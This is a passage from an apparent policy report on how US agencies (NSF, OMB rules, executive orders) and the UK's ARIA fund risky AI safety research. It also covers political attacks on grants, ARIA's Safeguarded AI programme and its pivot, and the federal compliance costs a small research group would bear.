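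The best-known successor was Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma. He published an annual *Wastebook* of federal spending and, in 2011, a report devoted to NSF. Washington Monthly's *Against the Golden Fleece Award* (2013) blames Proxmire for teaching politicians like Coburn to equate research with waste. In 2013 Congress adopted Coburn's amendment barring NSF from funding political science unless its director certified that a project promoted national security or American economic interests. NSF cancelled a round of political science grants that summer, and the restriction lapsed the following year.

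A 2024 report from the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation counted grants by theme rather than singling out individual oddities. It classed more than 10 percent of the NSF grants it examined, worth over $2 billion, as "questionable projects" that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or what it called neo-Marxist perspectives. The report put the share of new NSF grants with such themes at 0.29 percent in 2021 and 27 percent in 2024. These figures don't measure whether the research succeeded or how risky it was.

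### The grants NSF cancelled in 2025

In spring 2025 NSF began cancelling active grants. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from that April and May, which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained under freedom of information law. Many are from or about Zachary Terrell, an affiliate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

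The messages suggest that Terrell recommended cancelling grants from programmes that Congress had required NSF to run, and that he used a list from the office of Florida's governor. On 19 May he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funded. Democrats on the House science committee accused him of misleading them. The White House replied that he had been speaking for his own office, and that DOGE had only given agencies guidance on carrying out the president's order against DEI programmes. Strictly speaking, Kratsios was talking about new funding and Terrell about cancellations.

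It is unclear from the messages whether NSF cancelled any AI safety awards, because officials redacted the White House's list before releasing it. Alignment research has little to do with the topics FedScoop describes. Projects on false statements by chatbots would be most at risk of cancellation, because a hurried search for "misinformation" could pick them up.

### Executive Order 14332

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which gives political appointees a say over grants. According to Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, many people saw the order as a response to court rulings that the administration's abrupt cancellation of grants was illegal.

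The White House order *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025) starts from the principle that the government holds tax revenue in trust for the American people. Many of its examples of abuse are partisan, such as drag shows in Ecuador and training in critical race theory. It also accuses NSF of giving millions of dollars to develop "AI-powered social media censorship tools".

Other complaints in the order would find support among scientists of any party. It says that outside researchers cannot reproduce many federally funded results, and that universities spend a large part of their grants on buildings and administration. It also argues, much as critics of peer review have, that applicants who can afford legal and technical experts are more likely to win grants, so the best proposals sometimes go unfunded.

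Each agency must now name a senior appointee to oversee a new stage of review. Before the agency issues an award, the panel or program office must discuss the application with an appointee or their delegate, who must not "routinely defer" to its recommendation. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice. Only one expert in the field has to review a scientific application, and that expert can be the program officer.

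The order could both help and hurt speculative research. It directs agencies to fund a mix of recipients, some likely to produce immediate results and others with the potential for longer-term breakthroughs. An appointee who took this seriously could fund a speculative project that a panel had rejected. But awards should also include clear benchmarks for success, and appointees must check every year that each project is making substantial progress. A team measuring how often a chatbot deceives its users can meet these conditions easily, while a mathematician trying to define what it means for a machine to have goals may have nothing to report for years.

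The annual review must also include an "accountability mechanism" for the officials who selected the awards, but the order doesn't specify what this should be. If it penalized officials for choosing projects with few results after a year, it would encourage them to avoid risky projects, as critics of political oversight have long feared.

### The proposed rule on federal grants

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) proposed writing much of the order into the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules on managing, costing and auditing federal grants. Forty-one other departments and agencies joined the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The rules would themselves have the force of regulation, and OMB's later amendments would apply to all these agencies automatically.

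The proposal largely repeats the order's rules on selection. Senior appointees would review every discretionary award, meaning one that an agency chooses to make rather than one that a law or formula requires. They would check that each award is consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Peer review would remain advisory. An agency that had invited applications would not have to fund any of them.

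Agencies would also have to weigh good and bad outcomes equally when they considered an applicant's past performance. This may only be meant to stop them from overlooking good work. But if agencies applied it literally, it would hurt a researcher with one breakthrough and four failures, the kind of record that hits-based funders expect.

The termination clause goes further than the selection rules. Under the current guidance, an agency may end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", where the law permits. The proposal would let an agency suspend or end an award whenever it decides that doing so is in its own interest, with goals, priorities and the national interest as examples. Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026) compares this to "termination for convenience" in government procurement, which lets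 an agency drop a contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

A power to cancel grants before they end would hurt long projects most, even if officials used it without regard to risk or politics. If an agency cancelled one grant in ten each year at random, a one-year project would have a 90 percent chance of being completed and a five-year project only 59 percent. Researchers who knew this would have good reason to propose shorter projects.

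OMB argues that grant spending has outgrown the rules for overseeing it, and that agencies drifted from the purposes Congress had authorised, especially between 2021 and 2024. OMB relies heavily on the 2024 Senate report. Parts of the proposal would help outsiders. OMB wants calls for proposals in plain language, more recipients who have never held a federal award, and more awards that last several years without annual competition. A small alignment group might welcome these changes if it could trust the agency not to cancel its award before the work was finished.

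The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) objects that nobody would review an appointee's decision. An official could reject a university over an unrelated political quarrel and record only that its proposal did not advance the president's priorities. Others doubt that a few appointees can judge the science at an agency that funds tens of thousands of grants. In a statement that Vergano quotes, Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that the rule could give well-connected industries an effective veto over research into the dangers of their products. This could include AI safety research, some of which tests large companies' products. *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that David Miller, a physicist who worked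 on the search for the Higgs boson, pointed out that experiments in his field take decades to build.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

OMB had planned to finish the rule by 1 October and had received nearly 500,000 public comments by late July. Congress then passed a stopgap funding law that also bars OMB from completing the rule or putting it into effect before 11 December. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

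The rule is therefore not in force, but OMB can go ahead with it after 11 December unless Congress renews the ban. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an undated appeal to voters, warns that none of the proposed funding bills would renew it. The ban covers only the rule, so agencies can continue to apply the executive order.

In September the White House also considered an order on NIH alone. One version would have set up an outside committee of political appointees with a veto over NIH grants, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, wrote to the administration that the order would undermine efforts to fund research on scientific merit. By the next day, 23 September, the White House was dropping the plan, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter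 NIH purview* (2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* that it could still return in another form.

NSF had meanwhile begun to rewrite its rules to match OMB's proposal. Knott reports that it received more than 3,200 comments, many asking it to wait, and removed the matching provisions in late October. Under the new draft, NSF would also give grant recipients written notice and a chance to correct rule violations before acting against them.

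FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological and biomedical societies, points out that NSF's draft no longer mentions "changes in priorities" as a reason to end awards but still refers to the part of the Uniform Guidance that lets agencies end them for that reason. The draft does not specify which version of the guidance applies, so if OMB completes its rule, the broader termination power could apply to NSF grants without any further decision by NSF. NSF would also keep the right to cancel an award immediately to protect the "interest of the government", which the draft does not define.

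Other changes at NSF have gone the opposite way. In October it removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to the American Political Science Association's *Statement on the Removal of Language Prohibiting Political Interference in NSF Grants* (2026). Universities oppose the restrictions on foreign partnerships that remain in the draft rulebook, McKenzie reports in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026). The agency's acting head leaves at the end of the year, and the Senate has not confirmed a successor, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 23, 2026* (2026).

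### Failure or topic?

Hardly any of these attacks concerned a project that had tried something difficult and failed. Proxmire mocked research topics, often without finding out what the scientists had done. The Senate committee and Terrell's messages both classified grants by theme. The executive order's complaint about results that nobody can reproduce comes closest to an attack on failure, but the researchers had originally reported those results as successes, so the complaint would not apply to an honest negative result.

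The administration seems willing to accept considerable scientific risk when it likes the research question. According to *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026), it has promoted research into vaccine injuries, harms from 5G and alleged links between gender dysphoria and violence. Many specialists would consider some of these hypotheses very unlikely.

In the worked example of grants A and B, blame followed failure and so fell mainly on A, the long shot, but a grant can be blamed for its topic whether or not the project succeeds. Suppose an attack takes 1 unit from a grant's value to the decision-maker, and each grant has a 20 percent chance of provoking one. A falls from 2.5 units to 2.3 and B from 1.8 to 1.6, so A stays ahead. But if an odd title raises A's chance of an attack to 80 percent, and B has no chance of one, A falls to 1.7 and the decision-maker prefers B, at 1.8,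 because of A's title.

Speculative alignment research could be vulnerable in this way, because a project on machines that do not yet exist can sound like science fiction. A duller title might remove much of the danger without changing the research. Under the executive order, though, an appointee would discuss the application itself, and funding could depend on whether that person considered AI safety one of the president's priorities.

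### Did the attacks change what agencies funded?

Politicians have changed funding directly. Coburn's amendment stopped a round of grants, and the administration cancelled others. It is harder to tell whether fear of attack leads officers to reject proposals, or researchers to stop writing them, before any politician intervenes.

Much of the evidence is testimony, and it conflicts. Hutchinson lost his funders after the award, but he had a legal interest in blaming Proxmire because his libel suit claimed, according to Kasparek in *Proxmire Bulldog of the Senate*, that the award had left him unable to obtain grants. Berscheid and Hatfield suspect they lost money for the same reason, and Hatfield thinks the awards had "a chilling effect on research". Domjan's career hardly suffered. Scientists often lose grants, so a few careers cannot show what would have happened without the publicity.

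Proxmire's admirers also believe that he changed behaviour, and they regard this as an achievement. Taxpayers for Common Sense writes that agencies cut back, altered or cancelled a number of the projects he targeted. The group does not distinguish wasteful projects from good ones that officials dropped because they were embarrassed.

NSF adapted by screening project titles for their potential for ridicule, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Miser, Not an Ideologue*. The essay's invented example is "Mating Habits of the Peach Borer" becoming "Entomological Techniques for Enhancing Agricultural Productivity"; NSF never revealed any real ones. If the screening only changed titles, it protected unusual research from attack. Agencies at first tried to give out as little information as possible, but later learned to explain behavioural science to journalists in advance.

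The best systematic evidence comes from the NIH controversy of 2003. Joanna Kempner, a sociologist, surveyed 82 scientists whose grants had come under attack and published the results in 2008 as *The Chilling Effect*. About half said that they now kept potentially controversial words out of their applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics from their research. The survey relied on scientists' accounts of their own behaviour and had no comparison group of scientists who had escaped attack. They also worked on subjects such as sexual behaviour and drug use, where the controversy was moral. The results show researchers avoiding sensitive topics, but not choosing safer methods or more predictable projects.

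There is even less evidence about program officers. A better test would compare proposals and awards before and after an attack, both in the attacked field and in a similar field that politicians had ignored. NSF publishes its awards, so outsiders could compare those now. Comparing proposals would also require the rejected ones and a measure of risk that does not depend on how controversial they sounded.

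## Public money without panel consensus: NSF exploratory awards and the UK's ARIA

Since 1990 NSF has let its program officers make small awards without outside review, but they have left most of that power unused, which suggests they are cautious even when they need no panel. The UK went much further in 2022, when Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder that can expect most of its projects to fail. ARIA has since put £59 million into an approach to AI safety that its first director acknowledged many people considered impossible or impractical.

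### Awards without outside review

NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) ran from 1990 to 2006, according to Good Science Project, a US group that campaigns for better science funding. A program officer could give a promising but untested idea a small, short grant without asking reviewers. By 2009 NSF had replaced SGER with two kinds of award. RAPID pays for urgent research, such as data collection after a natural disaster. EAGER (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) pays for early work on untested ideas that might transform a field.

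NSF's rulebook limits an EAGER award to $300,000 over two years, and officers cannot use one for a project that is eligible for other NSF funding. Within those limits, the award suits speculative alignment work. It could pay a mathematician to spend two years on a new definition of machine agency, and the applicant would mainly have to convince one officer rather than a panel that disagrees about the approach.

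Officers could commit up to 5 percent of NSF's funds to SGER, but they spent only about 0.6 percent of its operating budget on it. With NSF's 2026 budget of about $8.75 billion (Faherty 2026, *New Science’s Report on the NSF*), those shares would be roughly $440 million and $50 million a year. EAGER and RAPID together did somewhat better at first. But in 2014 the journal *Science* reported that NSF was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted on EAGER, and in 2021 the number of EAGER awards was the lowest since 2010.

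According to *Science*, many program officers seemed uncomfortable making awards without outside reviewers. Good Science Project suggests that hardly anyone at a science agency wants to argue against peer review. One colleague asking what people in the field will think may be enough to deter an officer. If a project funded by an EAGER award fails, the officer has no good reviews to cite in defense of the decision, only their own judgment.

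The pandemic offers some support for this explanation. In 2020, when Congress was urging NSF to act, officers made far more RAPID awards than usual. A year later the number had dropped to a level last seen in 2014. NSF staff could evidently make awards without reviewers when the people above them wanted speed. But the pandemic also produced many urgent proposals, so the increase does not show how much of the usual reluctance comes from fear of blame.

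Other factors may also explain why spending stayed below the 5 percent ceiling, which officers were not required to reach. Every exploratory award leaves less money for proposals that reviewers have already praised, and a small grant may take nearly as much work to process as a large one. Researchers may also prefer to apply for grants that can support a laboratory for longer. The award counts cannot distinguish these explanations from fear of blame.

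An evaluation based on citations, expert interviews and a survey judged SGER "highly successful" at producing transformative results. This suggests that officers chose well, but they chose very few projects. If they had made eight times as many awards, they would have had to fund projects they ranked lower. Good Science Project wants NSF's leaders to tell officers that they are expected, not merely allowed, to use their power to make exploratory awards.

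### NSF's reforms of September 2026

Stone's statement of 10 September 2026 covers several ways of funding research that a panel might reject. These funding methods were at different stages when he wrote.

| Change | How it would work | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer awards | Exceptional researchers can request five years or more | Begun, in calls worth over $1.5 billion released on 17 August |
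| X-Labs | Temporary organisations pursue one defined scientific or technical objective | NSF announced the initiative in May |
| Short applications | Researchers submit a few pages and get a quick decision on a short grant | Expansion of EAGER and RAPID under way |
| Golden tickets | One reviewer can champion a proposal that the panel would not choose | Experiment promised |
| Distributed review | NSF spreads the reviewing more widely, usually by having applicants assess one another | Experiment promised |
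| Grand Research Challenges | NSF sets an objective and leaves the method to researchers | Announcements promised within weeks or months |

Golden tickets may work better than EAGER if officers' main worry is backing a proposal alone. An outside expert would have vouched for the proposal, and it would not need a high average score. But Stone also wants every funded proposal to meet a standard of scientific rigour, and if the panel decides what counts as rigorous, a proposal's critics could still block it. Under the 2025 executive order, a political appointee would also have to review the award.

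Distributed review is mainly meant to save time and paperwork. Its effect on risky proposals is hard to predict, since applicants competing for the same money have a motive to mark each other down. It could still help with theoretical alignment research, where most of the available experts may be applicants.

The long and short awards will probably go to different people. NSF is offering five years or more to "exceptional researchers", and reviewers are likely to judge who qualifies by past publications. Stone expects that researchers can often test blue-sky ideas quickly and cheaply, which justifies a short grant. A newcomer with a slow, speculative idea might qualify for neither.

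X-Labs would support full-time teams from several disciplines, with their own engineers and managers, outside the usual university laboratory. An alignment nonprofit could fit that description, but it would need an objective that NSF could define in advance, and researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field often disagree about what their objectives should be.

Nobody knows yet which of these reforms would improve what NSF funds. Faherty, who interviewed scientists connected with NSF, thinks the agency favours overly conservative research but finds too little evidence to judge most proposed remedies. Funders also have no accepted way to measure the quality of scientific output. NSF announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026 to study such questions. The office could give golden tickets to a random half of NSF's panels and compare what the two halves fund.

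The White House has also proposed cutting NSF's budget to $4 billion in 2027. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026. If Congress approved this one, the reforms would begin during a funding shortage, and the scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment dropped contested proposals when money became short.

### ARIA's permission to fail

The British government modelled ARIA on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and committed £800 million to it. The law that created ARIA lets it give particular weight to the potential benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. In its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), BEIS, the department then responsible for science, predicted that ARIA would fully achieve only a small fraction of its goals, but expected failed projects to yield useful by-products.

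The clause permits risk-taking but does not require it, although ARIA's chair wrote in 2026 that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. In practice, ARIA's officials can cite the clause when a politician complains that most of their projects failed, while NSF's program officers have no such clause.

Programme directors take most of the initiative at ARIA. They are scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs hired to design and run research programmes, and ARIA's chair wants them to be free to expand successful projects quickly and stop others. By March 2026 the agency had 86 staff and 15 programmes, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It has committed over £500 million and supports more than 200 research teams.

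The Act also exempted ARIA from two sets of rules that bind most public bodies. One is the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use it to demand ARIA's internal papers. Ministers argued that information requests were not the right way to scrutinise an agency with so few staff, Research Professional News (2021) reported, while a member of the House of Lords warned that the exemption would "engender mistrust". The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, also wanted ARIA covered, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. The government had to release its internal discussions of the exemption after the Commissioner ruled in favour of a news site that had requested them. Experts quoted in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) thought these discussions showed that the case for secrecy was weak.

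The other exemption was from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governed how public bodies buy goods and services. This exemption lets ARIA choose a supplier directly when it wants to move quickly. ARIA still runs competitions for some large contracts. A procurement list from ARIA (2026) includes an £8.3 million competition for partners in a neurotechnology programme, alongside a direct award of £35,000 for transcription software.

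Parliament kept a good deal of control over the money. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the UK's public audit office, examines ARIA's accounts every year, and ministers must lay the accounts and an annual report before Parliament. According to BEIS, ministers also appoint the board's non-executive majority and can demand information, attach conditions to ARIA's grant and give it orders on national security grounds. BEIS adds that the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints about ARIA's administration.

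### The guarantee that Safeguarded AI sought

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for ARIA's programme of that name. David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, argued that the usual safety tests can reveal a danger but give little assurance that none remains.

Suppose testers run 30,000 randomly chosen scenarios and see no harm. They can be about 95 percent confident that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios of the same sort, but they have learned little about the kinds of prompt they left out. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of a different form:

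For every starting condition *C* in the set *I*, P(unsafe outcome | *C*) ≤ *p*.

Here *I* is an infinite set of plausible situations in which people might use the system, and *p* is the highest risk they will accept. Some risk remains because the world is partly random, but the limit must hold in every situation in *I* rather than on average across a sample. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000.

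The plan was to use advanced AI to produce such guarantees, through a process Dalrymple called a "gatekeeper". AI models would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise definition of harm. Developers would then train a controller for the grid, and another AI would search for a proof that the controller stayed within the limit. A much simpler program would check the proof and reject it if it was invalid, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it.

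But they would have to trust the model of the world. Suppose a proof limits the risk to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important and the proof no longer guarantees anything. The overall risk could be as high as about 1 percent, a hundred times the proven limit. Dalrymple proposed that teams of people audit the models and that software monitor for signs that the real world no longer matched them. He also looked for applications that scientists already understood well and that were difficult because they had many interacting parts. These choices made a demonstration more likely to work, but they also excluded the open-ended settings in which people use chatbots.

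Dalrymple organised the work around three objections that sceptics would raise:

- **Nobody can specify real-world safety mathematically.** One group of teams would build a language for models, safety requirements and proofs.
- **A provably safe system could not compete.** Another team would train one that outperformed existing systems in simulation.
- **Nobody would use it.** Further teams would put safeguarded systems to work in industries such as energy or telecommunications.

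A review panel might have listed the same objections as reasons to reject the proposal.

His largest hope was that rival countries and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. He thought they might if researchers could make the approach work within 15 years and it captured more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. That conclusion came from a simplified game-theoretic model and depended on its assumptions.

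### How ARIA chose the teams

ARIA recruited teams through open calls for proposals. For the theory work, Dalrymple planned to treat each project as a starting hypothesis that researchers might drop after a few months. He would judge success largely by how much they built on each other's results, and partly by subjective review.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. Most are led by university mathematicians and computer scientists, but independent researchers lead two, including "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". The clearest case of speculative alignment work is Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", at the nonprofit Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience. Proposals like these would struggle in a competition that required applicants to explain in advance how they would validate a safe system.

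For the machine learning work, ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30 percent of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit. In the first phase, it offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. The winner would need strong security and a board to decide what was safe to publish, because Dalrymple thought successful methods could also help people misuse AI.

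### Why the plan changed

ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had turned out more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the nonprofit was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants.

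He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and Ant Rowstron, then ARIA's chief technology officer. The deadline for applications was close. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive, Ilan Gur, when they called him. Dalrymple mentions no outside panel in his account.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled its next call for industrial applications. The original idea was to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots, on the assumption that companies might not make dangerous models openly available. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's main page for the programme, says rapid AI progress disproved that assumption. Existing industrial projects could finish, and the theory teams kept their contracts and objectives. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

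In May 2026 Ammann issued a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she aimed to make society more resilient instead. The programme now focuses on software security, where AI could help engineers prove that critical programs are free of certain faults. A call that ran until 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme will end in late 2027.

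The change made much of the programme easier for outsiders to judge. They can test a verified firewall by trying to breach it, but would struggle to judge progress towards a worldwide agreement on safe AI. The theory teams still have very ambitious aims, including a common mathematical language for systems as different as software, power grids and epidemics.

Dalrymple gave a specific technical reason for this shift, and an agency afraid of embarrassment would be unlikely to publicise the cancellation of an £18 million competition, so fear of blame is a poor explanation. The new direction suited Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026 and had earlier run a US military programme on formally verified software, but there is no evidence that she asked for it. Still, when a few people can redirect a programme in one conversation, outsiders have little way to tell whether they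 are responding to evidence or their preferences have changed.

### What ARIA gave up to take these risks

ARIA shows that a government can fund speculative alignment theory, at least when it hires a programme director who believes in it. Dalrymple had been developing his vision for years. An equally speculative approach that did not use formal proofs would not have fitted his programme, and might have found no other director at ARIA to support it.

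Moving quickly also hurt teams that had spent months on proposals for the £18 million. They lost their chance for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals. ARIA limited the damage by honouring the contracts it had already signed, and long theoretical projects need that reliability more than almost anything else.

Financial accountability weakened least of the three kinds, though a clean audit does not show that ARIA picked the right applicants. Scientific accountability now depends more on ARIA's willingness to publish. Dalrymple invited criticism of his plan and changed the order of the calls in response, but outsiders cannot use freedom of information law to see how ARIA compared the applicants.

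ARIA has faced more political questions about secrecy, subject matter and foreign links than about failed research. Democracy for Sale, a British investigative newsletter, renewed the call for transparency in 2025, when news broke of a £50 million programme on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. In June 2026 a minister had to defend ARIA's spending abroad and said that more than 80 percent went to UK-based teams, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026). In September, members of the House of Lords asked why most of the partners that help ARIA commercialise research were American.

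Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, had resigned before that hearing. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that critics accused him of creating a conflict of interest by taking a senior role at Anthropic, a US AI developer. Fisher told the Lords that ARIA had no part in Clifford's decision. Nothing suggests that the new role affected Safeguarded AI, whose plan had changed months earlier. Such a conflict matters more at an agency that relies on the judgment of a few people and does not have to answer information requests.

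The tolerance of failure that the Act allows may also weaken with time. From February 2032 ministers can dissolve ARIA if both Houses of Parliament approve. Fisher told the Lords that the agency "still has to prove its existence". Projects with visible results will look more attractive as that date approaches.

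## What a US federal grant costs a small AI safety group in compliance

Two independent researchers lead alignment theory projects for ARIA. NSF rarely funds people without an institution, so in the United States these two would normally have to join or set up an organisation that can manage federal money. Doing so costs about the same whether the research is speculative or routine.

An $800,000 NSF grant over three years would not by itself require a non-profit with eight staff to undergo a single audit, probably the best-known burden of federal funding. Ordinary administration is the larger problem, and it could use up most of what the group receives for overhead (shared costs such as rent, insurance and bookkeeping).

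### Before the award

The group first registers on SAM.gov, the government's database of organisations that do business with it. Registration is free but can take weeks, and the group has to renew it every year.

The group then has to work out which rules apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, a programme's authorising statute comes first, followed by federal regulations, and then the agency's guidance and the terms of the award. Most of the everyday rules are in the Uniform Guidance. Among other things, the group needs written procedures for buying goods, handling conflicts of interest and deciding which costs it may charge to the grant. Universities have had such procedures for decades, but a group of eight people may have to write them from scratch.

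Someone with authority to bind the organisation must also certify, among other things, that the government has not barred the group from federal funding. A January 2025 executive order added a requirement that recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, and agree that this certification is material to the government's decision to pay.

That wording matters because, under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes. If a group recklessly overcharged $20,000 in salaries across twelve monthly payment requests, it could owe $60,000 in damages and at least $168,000 in penalties. Cases often settle for less, but a director with no compliance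 staff might reasonably hesitate to sign.

### Spending the money and closing the grant

Every cost charged to the grant has to be reasonable and necessary for the project. If the group uses a server half for the NSF project and half for something else, it can charge only half the server's cost to the grant.

Salaries require the most record-keeping. The group must base its salary charges on records of the work people actually did, and the percentages in the original budget are not enough. A researcher who divides the week between an NSF project and a donor-funded one has to account for the time spent on both, which takes some discipline in a small group where everyone helps with everything.

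Purchases above $15,000 generally require quotes from more than one supplier, and those above $350,000 require formal competition. A $40,000 cloud computing contract would therefore need competing quotes or a written case for using a single supplier. The group can raise the $15,000 threshold to as much as $50,000 if it documents why this is safe.

NSF expects a progress report every year, and the final report and public summary at the end. If the group passes $30,000 or more to another organisation as a subaward, it must report the subaward on SAM.gov. It must settle its remaining bills within 120 days of the grant ending and keep its records for three years after the final financial report.

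### When the single audit applies

An organisation needs an audit if it spends a total of $1 million or more across all its federal awards in one financial year, according to *Audit Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Federal money the group spends from a university's subaward counts towards the total, but payment for goods or services it sells as a contractor does not.

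The $800,000 award could not trigger the audit by itself, even if the group spent it all in one year. Spread evenly over three years, it comes to $266,667 a year. At that rate, three such awards running at once would stay under the limit, but a fourth would push the group's annual spending over it, to about $1.07 million.

A group over the threshold has to prepare financial statements and a schedule of its federal spending, then hire an independent auditor through a proper purchasing process. The auditor tests the group's financial controls and its compliance with the terms of its major awards. The group must make the results public and write a plan to correct any problems. If all its federal money is for research and comes from one agency, it can ask that agency to approve a narrower audit.

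A group below the threshold is exempt for that year, but officials can still inspect its records, so it has to keep much the same paperwork.

### A budget for $800,000

The group has no overhead rate agreed with the government, so it can claim a flat rate of up to 15 percent. The rate was 10 percent until October 2024. The flat rate applies to most direct costs, meaning those of the project itself, but not to equipment or the part of any subaward above $50,000.

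The budget below assumes that:

- the $800,000 includes overhead, and the group buys no equipment and makes no subawards;
- the group's real overhead, including the work of administering the grant, is 25 percent of direct costs;
- staff spend 200 hours setting up and closing the grant, and 6 hours a week administering it for 150 working weeks;
- an hour of staff time costs $75, including benefits;
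- spending is even, and the group sends NSF a bill at the end of each month.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $800,000 ÷ 1.15 | $695,652 |
| Overhead the group can recover | 15% of direct costs | $104,348 |
| Real overhead | 25% of direct costs | $173,913 |
| Overhead left for other donors to pay | $173,913 − $104,348 | $69,565 |
| Staff time on administration (part of real overhead) | 1,100 hours × $75 | $82,500 |
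| Cash needed if NSF reimburses after one month | 2 months' spending | $44,444 |
| Cash needed if NSF reimburses after three months | 4 months' spending | $88,889 |
| Federal spending per year | $800,000 ÷ 3 | $266,667 (no audit) |

Administration would take 79 percent of the overhead the group recovers, leaving about $22,000 over three years for rent, insurance and other overhead. This result depends heavily on the assumed hours. At three hours a week, administration would cost $48,750. At about eight hours a week, or one working day, it would use up all the recoverable overhead.

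If the group passed $100,000 to a university as a subaward, the flat rate would apply to only the first $50,000 of it, and recoverable overhead would fall slightly, to $97,826. The group could try to negotiate a rate that reflects its real costs. At 25 percent it would recover $160,000 in overhead, but it would have to document those costs for the government, and less of the $800,000 would be left for research.

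The cash figures may be too pessimistic. The Uniform Guidance lets agencies pay in advance if a recipient has sound procedures and financial systems, and an agency that reimburses costs should normally pay within 30 days of a proper request. But an agency can insist on reimbursement when it considers a recipient risky, and it may well see a new group with no federal record that way.

The budget also leaves out the cost of writing failed proposals. If a full proposal takes 120 hours and one in five succeeds, the group spends 600 hours, or $45,000, for each award it wins. Foundations also reject applicants, but a group loses less time on a rejection when the application starts with a conversation.

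### Why a university can spread the cost

A university's main advantage is that its specialists can do much of this work for many grants at once. A hypothetical university with 1,000 federal awards and 20 full-time compliance staff, each working 1,800 hours a year, would have 36 staff hours per award per year, compared with about 367 in the budget above. The university writes one purchasing policy for all 1,000 awards, and its staff already know what NSF will ask. The small group has to learn the same rules for a single grant, and has to start again if the person who learned them leaves.

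Universities also recover more overhead. Many have negotiated rates above 50 percent, although the government caps the administrative part at 26 percent. At 55 percent, a university would receive about $284,000 in overhead from an $800,000 award. That money helps maintain laboratories and libraries, but a university can still cope with a late payment much more easily than a group with a few months' money in the bank.

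At those rates, more of the government's money would go to direct research costs at the small group (about $696,000 of the award) than at the university (about $516,000). OMB's 2026 proposal would tell agencies to favour organisations with lower overhead rates, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). This could help small groups win awards, although a low rate may only mean that someone else is covering overhead costs such as rent.

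### How the OMB proposal would change the sums

The stopgap law blocks the proposal until at least 11 December 2026. Even if OMB then completes the rule, existing awards would stay under the version in force when the agency made them, according to *More Than a Funding Extension* (2026), a briefing from the accounting firm BDO. But the law firm Wiley Rein warns in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards, New Compliance Mandates* (2026) that agencies may try to write the new rules into grants they have already made.

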